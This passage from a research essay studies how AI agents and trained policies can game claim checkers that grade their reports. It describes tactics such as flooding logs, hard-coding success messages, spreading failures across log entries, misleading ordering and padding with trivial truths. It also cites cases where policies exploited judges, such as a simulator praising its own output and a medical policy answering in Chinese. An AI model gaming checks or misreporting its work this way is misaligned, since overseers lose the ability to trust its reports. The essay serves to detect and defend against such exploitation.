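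The line now appears twice in the log, in the command that created the script and in the script's output. For the claim "all 212 tests passed", each passage scores 12.6 under the table's assumptions, while the first test run scores 9.4 and the final one 3.5. A judge could count the two copies as separate confirmations unless it compares them and notices that the message is fixed text. A checker could discount both if it separated machine records, such as exit codes, from text the agent wrote.

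Judges sometimes accept an agent's false account of what happened. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a study of judges for web agents, describes a run in which an agent repeatedly failed to apply a filter and then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge, GPT-4o, repeated the claim as fact and passed the run.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured how well five judge models could tell false successes from real ones. Its metric was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to be a failure than a random real success. Guessing gives 0.5. On tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, no judge scored above 0.65, even when given the full specification of the correct outcome. The judges also rated failed runs as more likely to be failures when the agent admitted failing than when it claimed success.

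Confident language can't be the whole explanation. On a second benchmark, AppWorld, the judges saw only structured sequences of app calls, with no closing message to mislead them, and GPT-4o's best result was 0.537. These judges are also older than the model behind FaithDetector, which caught most unfaithful claims when given the complete record.

Some checkers use a language model to decide which passages are relevant before the judge reads them, and repeating the query in a passage can mislead this model too. Yu, Li and colleagues added one sentence to the start of passages that both people and the models had marked as irrelevant (*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, 2026). When the sentence was the query itself, Gemma-3-4B gave most of the passages its highest relevance rating, while Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were relatively robust. When the sentence only listed the query's words as an example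 of "word grouping", Qwen-3-8B still rated most passages irrelevant. The weakness therefore depends on the model, and all four models in the study were small.

### The simulator that praised its own output

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) provides the clearest example from training. It describes a model that simulates agents' environments, such as terminals, websites and phones, by reading an agent's action and predicting what the tool would return. During reinforcement learning, a language model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

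The simulator learned to add assurances to the predicted outputs, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also learned to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate.

The developers made three changes. For some of the data, a program checked whether the prediction was right, and they combined these results with the judge's scores in a ratio of one to nine. They told the judge to require an exact match wherever the real output was predictable, so inserting praise there earned no reward. They also removed the reasoning from the simulator's response before judging, leaving only the predicted output.

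This shows that a policy can discover in training that success messages in tool output raise a judge's score. It is only an analogue of an agent deceiving a claim checker, because a simulator writes all the tool output and no real program runs to contradict it. Most of the tool output a coding agent receives comes from programs, and the agent can add a false assurance only by making one of them print it. The judge also scored the simulator's text directly, so no retriever had to find the assurance and no separate report relied on it.

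Other models have raised their scores by praising their own work. Yang and colleagues mention SALMON, an earlier project whose assistant ended its answers by calling them helpful or perfect, until the developers added a principle against it. But they also cite a test in which fixed persuasive answers, with no information about the task, won less than 1% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers, so general praise may do little by itself. A printed line that names the 212 tests is more specific and matches the claim that the retriever is searching for.

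### Planted evidence in automated fact-checking

Researchers have long worried about false evidence in fact-checking systems, usually from an outside attacker. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) divides attacks into camouflaging, which hides relevant evidence, and planting, which adds deceptive evidence. Flooding a log resembles camouflaging, and hard-coding a success message resembles planting.

*Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (2022) planted machine-written documents in the evidence collections of systems built for three fact-checking benchmarks, and the systems' performance dropped sharply.

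*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) surveys 13 attacks that alter evidence. In one, accuracy kept falling as the attackers added more fabricated articles. Claims were most vulnerable when the original collection held too little evidence to support or refute them. Agents make many such claims. If an agent reports that a page works on phones but never tested it on one, the log contains no failed test, and a printed line reading "mobile layout OK" would be the only evidence.

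Another attack in the survey resembles what reinforcement learning might produce. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to write evidence that raised a checker's estimate that a claim was supported. This text misled the checker about claims that the real evidence refuted and claims it neither supported nor refuted. But the researchers trained GPT-2 for this purpose, whereas a coding agent would have to discover the trick while learning to do its job. Their checker was also built on BERT, another early model.

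The survey also describes Fact2Fiction, an attack on checkers that split a claim into parts. The attack splits the claim in the same way and uses the checker's published explanations to write false evidence against each part. A policy trained only on a score doesn't receive these explanations. If a developer added them to the training feedback, perhaps to help the policy learn faster, the feedback would also reveal which evidence had been decisive.

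An agent has an advantage over these attackers because it writes its own claims, while they have to work with somebody else's. It can fit the claim to the planted line, or the line to the claim. But the checker also has an advantage, because a log can record which command produced each output, while a web page often gives no reliable indication of who produced it. As long as the agent can't alter past entries, the failing test run also stays in the log, even if many success messages follow it.

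### Honest agents quote the log too

Accurate reports also reuse the log's exact words. In the table, the honest claim "3 tests failed" retrieves the final run because it repeats what the test runner printed. A looser claim, such as "a few checks still need attention", shares no words with that output. A developer who treated copied wording as a sign of exploitation would penalise the reports that are easiest to verify.

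Rashid and Kellis tested when shared words help retrieval. They re-sorted the ten best results from each search by a simple measure dominated by overlapping words and characters. This made the results worse on the lightly reworded mathematics problems, but on the household tasks it closed 26% to 36% of the gap between having a correct result in the top ten and having one in first place. Their explanation is that the mathematics benchmark had been built so that shared words pointed to the wrong answer, whereas the wording in the household records varied by chance and still carried information about the task.

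Reports from an untrained policy probably resemble the household records. Nobody has selected their wording to mislead a retriever, so a claim that shares many words with a passage is usually about the same thing. Training against the checker could change that by reinforcing wordings that get false claims accepted. If so, a developer who measured the retriever's accuracy only before training would overestimate its accuracy afterwards.

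Learning to quote the log can also be harmless. Suppose a checker requires support for every claim but often fails to find the evidence for the policy's early paraphrases. It accepts 70% of true claims and 20% of false ones. After the policy learns to quote, the checker accepts 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones. If 80% of claims are true throughout, the checker reward rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while the true reward stays at 0.80. This isn't exploitation, and a true claim is still 50 percentage points more likely to pass than a false one.

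If quoting raised the acceptance rate of false claims to 70% instead, true claims would be accepted only 20 percentage points more often, and the policy would gain much less by being accurate. This could easily happen with test results, because a long repair usually includes at least one passing run that the policy can quote.

A developer can tell these cases apart only by checking where the quoted passage came from and what happened after it. "212 tests passed" and "3 tests failed" both quote the log, but only the second comes from a run of the final code.

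## Failures that no single log entry shows

Flooding a log and rewording a claim both keep the judge from finding a passage that would refute the claim. In a distributed failure, no single passage refutes the claim. Each log entry looks acceptable by itself, and only a reader who combines several can see that the report is wrong.

Suppose the payment repair leaves these three entries, hundreds of passages apart:

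- Before changing anything, the agent lists the test suite. It has 212 tests, and 14 of them, in a file called test_legacy.py, cover refunds.
- The agent finds that this file slows down every run, so it changes the test settings to skip it.
- At the end, the agent runs the tests and gets "198 passed".

The report's claim that "The full suite passes" is false, because the 14 tests most relevant to the repair never ran. The judge needs all three log entries to be sure of this. The listing shows that the skipped file contains important tests, the settings change shows that the 14 missing tests were skipped rather than deleted as duplicates, and the final run shows that the agent didn't restore the file before testing.

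### One search per claim

A checker that searches once uses "the full suite passes" as its query. Embedding search would probably return the final run and several earlier passing runs. The settings change shares no words with the claim and concerns configuration rather than results, so it would rank low. The judge then receives a clean test run and accepts the claim. Requiring supporting evidence for the claim doesn't help, because the clean run appears to provide it.

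If the retriever finds each of the three entries with probability 0.8, and the three results are independent, it finds all of them with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

If a retriever finds each relevant entry 80% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all the evidence for a claim 51% of the time when three entries are needed to refute it and 33% of the time when five are needed. To find all three entries 90% of the time, it would have to find each one 96.5% of the time. Suppose the judge reads a complete set of evidence correctly 90% of the time, and the checker accepts any claim it can't refute. A false claim then passes 28% of the time when one entry is enough to refute it and 54% of the time when three are needed.

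Treating the three retrievals as independent is a simplification. With an 80% chance of finding each entry, the chance of finding all three could be anywhere from 40%, if the misses never coincide, to 80%, if they always do. The individual chances would also differ. If the retriever found the final run 95% of the time, the listing 40% and the settings change 20%, it would find all three only about 8% of the time under independence.

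Searching again can help, but the second query often depends on what the first search returned. Once the checker has read the settings change, it can search for "test_legacy.py", an exact and rare name that finds the listing directly. The report never mentions that file, so the query couldn't have come from the report alone. Suppose the first search finds the settings change 80% of the time, and follow-up searches then find each of the other two entries 95% of the time. The checker now finds all three 72% of the time instead of 51%. But if the first search finds the settings change only 20% of the time, the checker can't find all three more than 20% of the time unless some other clue leads it to that change.

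Part of the evidence is also that a test run is missing from the log. The agent might have run test_legacy.py separately, and if every test passed, the report would be roughly true. To rule this out, the checker has to establish that no such run exists anywhere after the settings change, which no retrieved passage can show.

Links between entries would make these failures easier to trace. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes a record of how a run unfolded from a record of which evidence supports which claim, and notes that different runs can share the same support links. A run that skipped the refund tests and one that included them could both link "the full suite passes" to a clean test result. None of the benchmarks the survey lists evaluates the complete chain from actions to claims.

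In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a data-analysis agent build such links as it worked. The system automatically records which variables each calculation used. The agent then attaches a plain-language claim to a result, and for each further conclusion it names the earlier claims that support it. A judge could recover support for 87.61% of the claims in this agent's answers, compared with 78.52% for the best conventional agent tested.

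But Jin and colleagues point out that these links guarantee a claim's source, not its truth. For example, an agent could link the claim "the full suite passes" to the result "198 passed". The final record also keeps only what supports the answer, so it would show a settings change that undermines the answer only if the system had automatically recorded that change as an input to the test run.

### True claims that mislead together

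A report can also mislead when every atomic claim in it is true. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deception by language models, distinguishes fabrication from omission and "pragmatic distortion", in which true statements mislead through framing or selective emphasis. If the agent writes "Fixed the refund rounding error. 198 tests passed" and omits the skipped file, both claims would still pass a perfect claim checker.

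A report can also mislead through the order of its statements. Suppose the agent passed all 212 tests and then edited the refund code. It reports, "Fixed the refund rounding error. Ran the full suite, and all 212 tests passed." Both statements are true, but most readers would conclude that the tests were run on the fixed code.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark that tests whether automatic checkers notice when events are told in a misleading order. It is built from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new story in the shuffled order. In one original summary, a man's violence comes before a breakup. The altered version puts the woman's outing with another man first, so the outing seems to have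 provoked the violence.

The four difficulty levels differed in the share of event pairs in the wrong order, from 80–90% in the easiest to 5–15% in the hardest. The table gives each checker's AUROC for telling accurate summaries from deceptive ones; random guessing would score 50%.

| Checker, all using GPT-4o-mini | Average | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, which checks each fact alone | 50.5% | 49.7% |
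| A judge that compares the whole texts | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore, which checks facts and their order | 65.3% | 57.9% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected from its design. The whole-text judge did better but still missed a lot, so reading the whole text doesn't fully solve the problem, at least with a small model. The largest open model tested had 70 billion parameters, and current frontier models might do much better.

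DoveScore is the researchers' own method. It verifies the events and the descriptive facts separately, then compares the order of the verified events in the two texts:

DoveScore = α · S_E · S_EO + (1 − α) · S_D

Here S_E and S_D are the shares of events and descriptive facts that are correct, and α is the share of all facts that are events. The order score, S_EO, is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Because it averages over all pairs, one reversal barely changes it, even if that reversal is decisive. A report with ten events has 45 pairs, so moving the test run from before the last edit to after it could reverse a single pair and lower S_EO only to 0.98.

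Checking the order of events is easier with a log than with a story, because the log records when everything happened, while a story checker has to work out the sequence. But accurate reports often group work by topic instead of by time, so a log checker should penalise a departure from the log's order only when it changes what a result appears to establish.

The claims in a text can also all be true but describe different things that share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a biography of "Dick Hanley" that mixes facts about a man in American football with facts about a swimmer. FActScore can find support for every fact. An agent's report on "the payment service" could similarly combine the test server's health check with the live server's version number.

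As with vague or narrow claims, learning to write such reports isn't exploitation if the true reward measures only the accuracy of each claim. To count the harm, a developer has to define the true reward by what a reader would conclude from the whole report.

### How an average hides a false claim

Under fractional scoring, adding trivial truths reduces the penalty for a false claim, even when the checker catches it. If a report makes four claims and one is false, adding sixteen trivial truths raises its score from 0.75 to 0.95, which reduces the penalty from 0.25 to 0.05.

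That matters once the reward includes other terms. Suppose a designer adds 0.1 for any report that claims the job is finished, and an honest report that admits the skipped tests earns 1 without this bonus. A four-claim report containing the false claim then earns 0.15 less than the honest report, while a twenty-claim report containing it earns 0.05 more.

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that padding easily inflates such scores. A biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times, and models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could score above 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge. CORE counts a claim only if it is informative and no other counted claim already implies it. It identifies uninformative claims using a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, which a person or a language model can write.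 For coding reports, a careless list might include "the tests pass", which would make the checker discard the claim that most needs checking.

Policies have learned to pad in actual training runs, though the checkers graded factual answers rather than reports of agent work. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of a reward based on VeriScore. With F supported claims out of T, the full reward was

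F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term measures accuracy, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
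|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The model trained for accuracy and detail had the best factual scores but the worst answers, because it added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that he practised immigration law, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

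Unsupported claims fell by about half, though, so the model was not simply adding true claims to the same number of errors. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to pad its answers, but not that a policy will use padding to protect a false claim.

The accuracy term favours long answers even without the detail bonus. A perfectly accurate report with four claims earns 4/5, or 0.80, while a report with 20 claims, one of them false, earns 19/21, or about 0.90. The "+1" in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also gives the longer report a higher score despite its false claim.

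Chen, Asai and colleagues saw the same kind of padding when they used VeriScore as a comparison reward. Their model drifted towards irrelevant or trivially true statements, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. They also tried rewarding the share of claims that no document contradicted, which resembles a log checker that accepts whatever it can't refute. The model again learned to write true but less relevant statements. Policies trained with an optimistic checker similarly padded their explanations with irrelevant features.

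### Scoring by the worst claim or by required topics

All-or-nothing scoring prevents dilution because the worst claim sets the score, so adding sixteen trivial truths doesn't change it. The all-or-nothing reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues used left the AlpacaEval score nearly unchanged at 53.9. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which used this reward as a comparison method, describes its signal as sparse but robust.

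When a report passes only if the checker accepts every claim, each additional claim makes it more likely to fail. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently. An accurate report with four claims then passes 81% of the time, and one with 20 claims passes 36% of the time. This rewards the policy for making fewer claims, and it may leave out ones the reader needed.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether this training makes answers less informative. After all-or-nothing training, biographies contained an average of 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped false claims. However, when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was too weak, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers.

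Worst-claim scoring can't detect omissions, so a designer could instead list topics that every report must cover, such as which tests the agent skipped. The table shows how five versions of the payment report would score with a perfect checker. Each version contains the same three true claims about the repair. The required-topic rule gives a score of 1 to any report that mentions skipped tests.

| The report also says | Average | Worst claim | Required topic |
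|---|---|---|---|
| "The full suite passes" | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| "The full suite passes", and sixteen trivial truths | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| "198 tests passed" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "198 tests passed" and "no tests were skipped" | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| "198 tests passed" and "14 refund tests were skipped" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last report does well under every rule. When a report must cover a topic, the policy has to make a claim that the checker can test instead of leaving the topic out, though it may still answer dishonestly. The requirement also improves the search, because "no tests were skipped" is a much better query for finding the settings change than "the full suite passes".

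Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how well scores that average over claims work on factual answers. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 queries, then made two altered copies of each answer, one without its most important fact and one with that fact wrong. On open-ended queries, FActScore gave the original answers an average of 83.62%, those without the key fact 83.58%, and those with the key fact wrong 78.84%. Averaging therefore lowered the score only slightly when the key fact was wrong and hardly at all when it was missing.

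One rule used GPT-4o to mark which claims were vital to the query, then flagged any answer with an unsupported vital claim. For queries with a single correct answer, it flagged 89.53% of the answers altered to include a wrong key fact, but also 45.03% of the original answers. Another rule flagged any answer that lacked a vital item from a list based on source documents. It flagged 68.10% of the answers with the key fact removed and 54.30% of the originals. Some of the originals may have contained real errors or gaps, but using either rule as a reward would penalise many unaltered answers.

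The required-item rule did even worse on open-ended queries, where it flagged 91.18% of the incomplete answers and 87.22% of the originals. The lists for these queries averaged nearly ten vital items, against about three for single-answer queries, so an answer had more chances to miss one. For agent reports, this favours a short list of required topics. But the designer of a short list must know in advance what might go wrong, and a policy may learn to cover each topic with a vague sentence.

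### Whether training would teach a policy to split failures

A policy may learn to spread a failure over several log entries, but this is still a prediction. The training runs in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* did not test it, because the models were trained to give factual answers and produced no agent logs.

A policy could learn to produce these failures without planning to. GRPO applies a run's advantage to every action in the run, including a settings change made hours before the report. If false claims that take three log entries to refute pass more often than those that take one, training makes the actions that led to the three-entry claims more common. But the signal is weak, because the same update also reinforces every other action in the run. The policy must also produce such failures often enough for training to reinforce them.

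In ordinary long tasks, the evidence of a failure is already spread across several log entries. Agents skip a slow test for a sensible reason and forget to restore it, or make a change that invalidates an earlier result. One of the coding agents that Yang and colleagues examined credited a fix to a pull request that had merged before the fix existed. A reader needs the times of both the merge and the fix to see the error, and no checker had trained that agent to keep those two pieces of evidence apart.

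The proportion of distributed failures can rise during training without the policy learning anything new about splitting failures across log entries, so even a rise wouldn't confirm the prediction. Suppose 100 reports initially contain 20 false claims that one entry can refute and five that require several. If training removes 16 of the first kind and none of the second, the distributed share rises from 20% to 56%.

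A test of whether training rewards the retrieval gap would compare two policies that start from the same model and train on the same tasks. One policy's checker runs a single search, while the other's receives every entry needed to judge each claim. If the gap is rewarded, distributed failures per 100 comparable tasks should rise during training, and rise more with the single-search checker. If they rise with both checkers, the likelier causes are longer runs or changes in how the agents work. If they rise only with the single-search checker, and the judge rejects that policy's false claims once it receives the missing entries, then training has rewarded the retrieval gap.

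## Testing a checker before and during training

Developers usually test a checker on a fixed set of claims from reports the policy wrote before training, which people have labelled true or false. As training removes the false claims that the checker catches, the checker's catch rate on later reports can fall even though the checker hasn't changed.

A developer can partly correct for this by recording the catch rate for each kind of false claim, then averaging those rates, weighted by how common each kind is in current reports. This works only for the kinds in the test set.

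### Verdicts on the policy's own answers

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, found that a checker's accuracy on labelled claims didn't predict what it would do as a reward. They used GRPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters to answer medical questions by searching medical texts. A checker split each answer into claims and labelled each one as supported by the retrieved passages, contradicted by them, or neutral. The reward was

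R = B · (1 + φ) + P

Here B measures how well the answer matches a reference answer, with some credit for length, and P is a penalty for bad formatting. φ is the average of the checker's verdicts, weighted by its confidence, where a supported claim counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a contradicted one as −1.5.

Ji and colleagues trained the model with four different checkers and kept everything else the same. One checker used Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, and picked the label to which it gave the highest probability. A version of Meditron trained for this task had earlier scored 81.2% on labelled claims. But during training, the checker labelled 97% to 99% of claims as neutral, so φ was close to zero for every answer and the policy could not learn from the verdicts. A much smaller classifier, which had scored 84.1% on a different test, labelled 54.0% of claims as supported.

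Much of the problem came from software outside the judge, which cut the retrieved evidence off after 256 tokens and left only a sentence or two of each passage. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased the share of supported claims from 0% to 35.7%. A test set that pairs each claim with its evidence in advance can't reveal a fault like this.

Another checker used GPT-4o-mini, with a prompt that discouraged neutral verdicts, and called 86.1% of claims supported. The policy learned to exploit it, and each countermeasure led to a new shortcut:

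| Change to the training | What the policy did next |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as the checker | Cut its answers from 394 characters to 130 on average, leaving fewer claims to contradict |
| Penalty for very short answers | Wrote 216 characters on average, but stopped searching in 98% of cases |
| Small bonus for searching | Searched in 96.6% of cases, but cut its answers to 141 characters |
| Limits on searches and turns, set by the question's difficulty | Wrote 64.4% of its answers in Chinese, which the English-language checker was apparently less likely to contradict |

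An instruction to answer in English ended the last shortcut. Here, a policy was observed exploiting a retrieval-based claim checker during training, though the claims were about medicine rather than an agent's work.

Ji and colleagues conclude that a checker that labels a moderate share of claims as supported trains a better model than one that labels a high share as supported. Their quality scores are weak evidence for this because they differ little and each comes from a single training run. Similarity to doctors' reference answers was 0.600 with the small classifier, 0.591 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.599 with the checker that labeled nearly every claim neutral. The share of supported claims also depends on the policy. The small classifier labeled 54.0% of claims as supported for one model and 85.3% for another, Qwen3-4B, which didn't develop the shortcuts.

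The study does support a test that takes little compute. Before training, a developer can have the policy write several reports on each of a few hundred tasks and measure how much the checker's scores vary among reports on the same task. If, for most tasks, every report gets the same score, the policy will learn little, however accurate the checker is. The developer should repeat the test during training, because the reports will change.

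### Planting a failure and keeping a clean copy

A developer needs logs in which the truth is known to test whether a checker's scores are right, because the spread of scores doesn't show this. In a paired test, the developer plants a failure in a finished run and keeps a clean copy. The checker should reject a claim of success for the log with the failure and accept the same claim for the clean copy. Because it must get both right, a checker can't do well by rejecting everything, and one that guessed at random would get only a quarter of the pairs right. Sanayei and colleagues also used injected faults to test Sauron.

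The failure should come from a real change to the environment. In the payment repair, the developer could put a bug back into the refund code and rerun the agent's commands. Editing "212 passed" to "3 failed, 209 passed" in the log would be quicker, but the rest of the log might contradict the edit, and the checker could catch the failure only because of that contradiction.

A small suite for the payment repair could contain one pair for each tactic:

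| Tactic and claim | Log with the failure | Clean copy | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding: "All tests pass" | Three tests fail, then the agent reruns passing tests 20 times | All tests pass, then the agent makes the same reruns | The last full test run |
| Filtering: "The linter found no problems" | The agent's command removes the lines that report errors | The agent prints the full output, which has no errors | The linter command and its output |
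| Quoting an old result: "212 tests passed" | The suite passes, the agent edits the code, and three tests fail | The agent edits the code, and then the suite passes | The last edit and the last full run |
| Printing a success message: "All 212 tests passed" | A script prints this message although three tests fail | The script prints it after every test passes | The test runner's exit code |
| Distributed failure: "The full suite passes" | The agent skips test_legacy.py, and 198 tests pass | The agent restores the file, and 212 tests pass | The test listing, the settings change and the last run |
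| Padding: "All tests pass", with sixteen trivial truths | Three tests fail | All tests pass | The last full test run |

For padding, the developer also needs to compare the whole report's score with an honest report's score, because the checker may catch the false claim and still give the padded report a high average. The developer needs to test each tactic with many different logs to see whether it reliably gets false claims accepted.

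The suite should measure retrieval and judgment separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that it includes 50 failing logs that test for flooding, and that the checker accepts whatever it can't refute. The developer first finds that the retriever returns the last full test run for 20 of the logs. The developer then gives the judge the last full test run for all 50 logs, and the judge rejects the false claim in 45. If these errors are independent, the whole checker should catch about 18 of the 50 false claims.

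If the judge catches only 12 false claims when the decisive passage appears alongside the other retrieved passages, those other passages are probably misleading it. If the judge had rejected only 25 false claims when given the right passage, better retrieval alone couldn't fix the checker. Extraction needs a separate count because the extractor may drop a false claim before the search starts.

### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

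Perturbation tests make small changes to a correct run. Renaming a file, adding an unrelated directory listing or rewording a true claim shouldn't change the checker's verdict. Moving the last edit to after the final test run should change it, because the finished code is then untested.

Froger and colleagues built a verifier for Gaia2 whose rules translate directly into such tests. An agent may read freely and complete independent actions in any order, but it must use the right identifiers and respect dependencies between actions. An extra calendar search should therefore not change the verdict, but an email to the wrong contact should. This verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs, compared with 72% for a language-model judge alone. The developers still had to fix its first version after an agent exploited it during training, so testing on labelled runs doesn't replace searching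 for exploits.

Rewording a false claim while keeping the log fixed is the most informative change for predicting exploitation, because training would tend to reinforce whichever wording passes most often. Comparing each false report with an honest report of the same run also gives the selection error that Arunkumar and colleagues used in their audit.

### Using another model as an attacker

A prepared suite covers only the tactics its designer thought of. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, used a model to search for others. Their verifiers were programs, such as test suites, that graded the results of agents' work. They first moved each verifier into a separate environment, so that an agent could affect it only through the files it submitted. They then repeated three steps:

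1. **Attack:** a model reads the verifier's code and tries to earn full reward without doing the task. A judge confirms whether it succeeded.
2. **Repair:** a second model, the fixer, studies the successful attack and changes the verifier or the list of files it accepts.
3. **Validation:** a reviewer model rejects repairs that weaken the checks or change the task. The repaired verifier must still accept known honest solutions, and a new agent must be able to solve the task without help.

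The loop ended when the attacker stopped finding exploits or the budget ran out. GPT-5.6-Luna both attacked and repaired 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, and three stronger models then attacked the repaired versions. The table shows how often their attempts succeeded.

| Stronger attacker | Without the verifier's code, before and after | With the verifier's code, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5%, 7.8% | 82.4%, 49.3% |
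| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9%, 12.1% | 99.3%, 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2%, 8.2% | 83.3%, 40.2% |

Honest agents' solve rates changed by no more than about two percentage points. Repeating the search after every repair made attacks succeed less often than repairing once. With access to the code, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of attempts after the full loop, compared with 83.3% when the fixer received up to 15 successful attacks at once and made a single validated repair. Skipping validation of the single repair lowered the success rate from 83.3% to 72.5%, but honest agents then solved fewer tasks.

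A developer could use this method on a claim checker by giving the attacker a log with a planted failure and asking it for a false report that the checker accepts. After each repair, the checker would still have to accept accurate reports. Zeng and colleagues didn't test claim checkers, so their success rates may not carry over.

### What a weaker attacker can miss

The loop may stop because the attacker isn't good enough to find the remaining exploits. In the table, a stronger attacker that reads the code still succeeds 40% to 63% of the time. A policy in training usually can't read the checker's code and isn't asked to cheat, so the lower success rates are more relevant in that respect, but it also makes far more attempts than the attacker.

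Suppose a certain wording gets false claims accepted and appears in one of every 10,000 reports. An attacker that makes 45 attempts has less than a 0.5% chance of finding it. A training run with 500 steps of 256 reports would produce the wording about 13 times over the whole run. That is probably too few for it to spread. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, no exploit took hold when the expected number of rewarded answers was below about two per step. But if training made the wording more common for some other reason, the policy could start to exploit a gap that the attacker had almost no chance of finding. A developer should therefore repeat the attack during training and include the latest version of the policy among the attackers.

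### A critic that trains alongside the policy

An opposing model can also help determine the reward. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a biography and another, the critic, picks the claim it predicts is most likely to be wrong. An outside validator checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0; otherwise, the rewards are reversed. Both models train on these rewards, so the critic can adapt as the writer's mistakes change.

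Let R(c) be 1 if claim c is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect critic would give the writer

reward = the smallest R(c) among all claims in the text

This is all-or-nothing scoring, but the checker has to examine only one claim. For the payment report, a good critic would question "all tests pass" and ignore the changelog claim, so the checker could spend its whole search budget on the test results.

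Wu and colleagues compared this with FactTune-FS, which checks every fact, on eight-sentence biographies of 50 people. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Facts that were correct | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Validator calls in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.3% | 22.5 | 12.0 | None |
| Checking every fact | 86.7% | 25.1 | 3.8 | 438,949 |
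| Checking the critic's choice | 88.9% | 24.3 | 3.0 | 76,800 |

The critic reduced the number of checks by a factor of 5.7 without lowering accuracy. After training, the writer stated about 27 facts per biography instead of 34, but slightly more of them were correct. However, the biographies had a fixed number of sentences, which limited how much the writer could have shortened them.

A critic can learn to miss the same false claims as the validator. Suppose it correctly flags "the full suite passes", but the retriever misses the change that skipped some tests. The critic then gets no reward for the flag. If this happens often enough, training would teach it to stop flagging such claims, and the policy could keep making them without penalty. This is a prediction, since Wu and colleagues worked with facts that could usually be checked against Wikipedia. Training the critic partly on logs with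 planted failures might prevent the problem, because the developer knows which claims are false without relying on the checker.

### Comparing the reward with a panel

Once training starts, the developer needs a second estimate of the true reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes how to get one from a panel of stronger judges. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a list of weighted criteria, such as facts the answer should mention. A language model, called the training verifier, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it credited.

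In each subject, training ran once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test questions. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers by the same criteria, but its judgments never affected training.

The researchers then looked at newly credited criteria, which the training verifier credited at the current checkpoint but not at the previous one. A new credit counted as wrong only if all three panel judges rejected it:

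exploitation rate = weight of the wrong new credits / weight of all new credits

| Training verifier | Subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

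Although the first column of percentages covers all criteria and the second covers only those the policy had just learned to satisfy, the contrast shows how little a test before training can reveal. A verifier that wrongly credited about one criterion in ten on the untrained model's medical answers was wrong about most of the later gains it rewarded.

Under the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, while the panel's score rose much less and levelled off. In the medical run, the panel's score peaked at step 250 of 475. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. This became full exploitation, with the reward rising while quality fell. Under the strong verifier, the HealthBench gains lasted. The weak-verifier result also held for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, whose exploitation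 rates rose by about 25 points.

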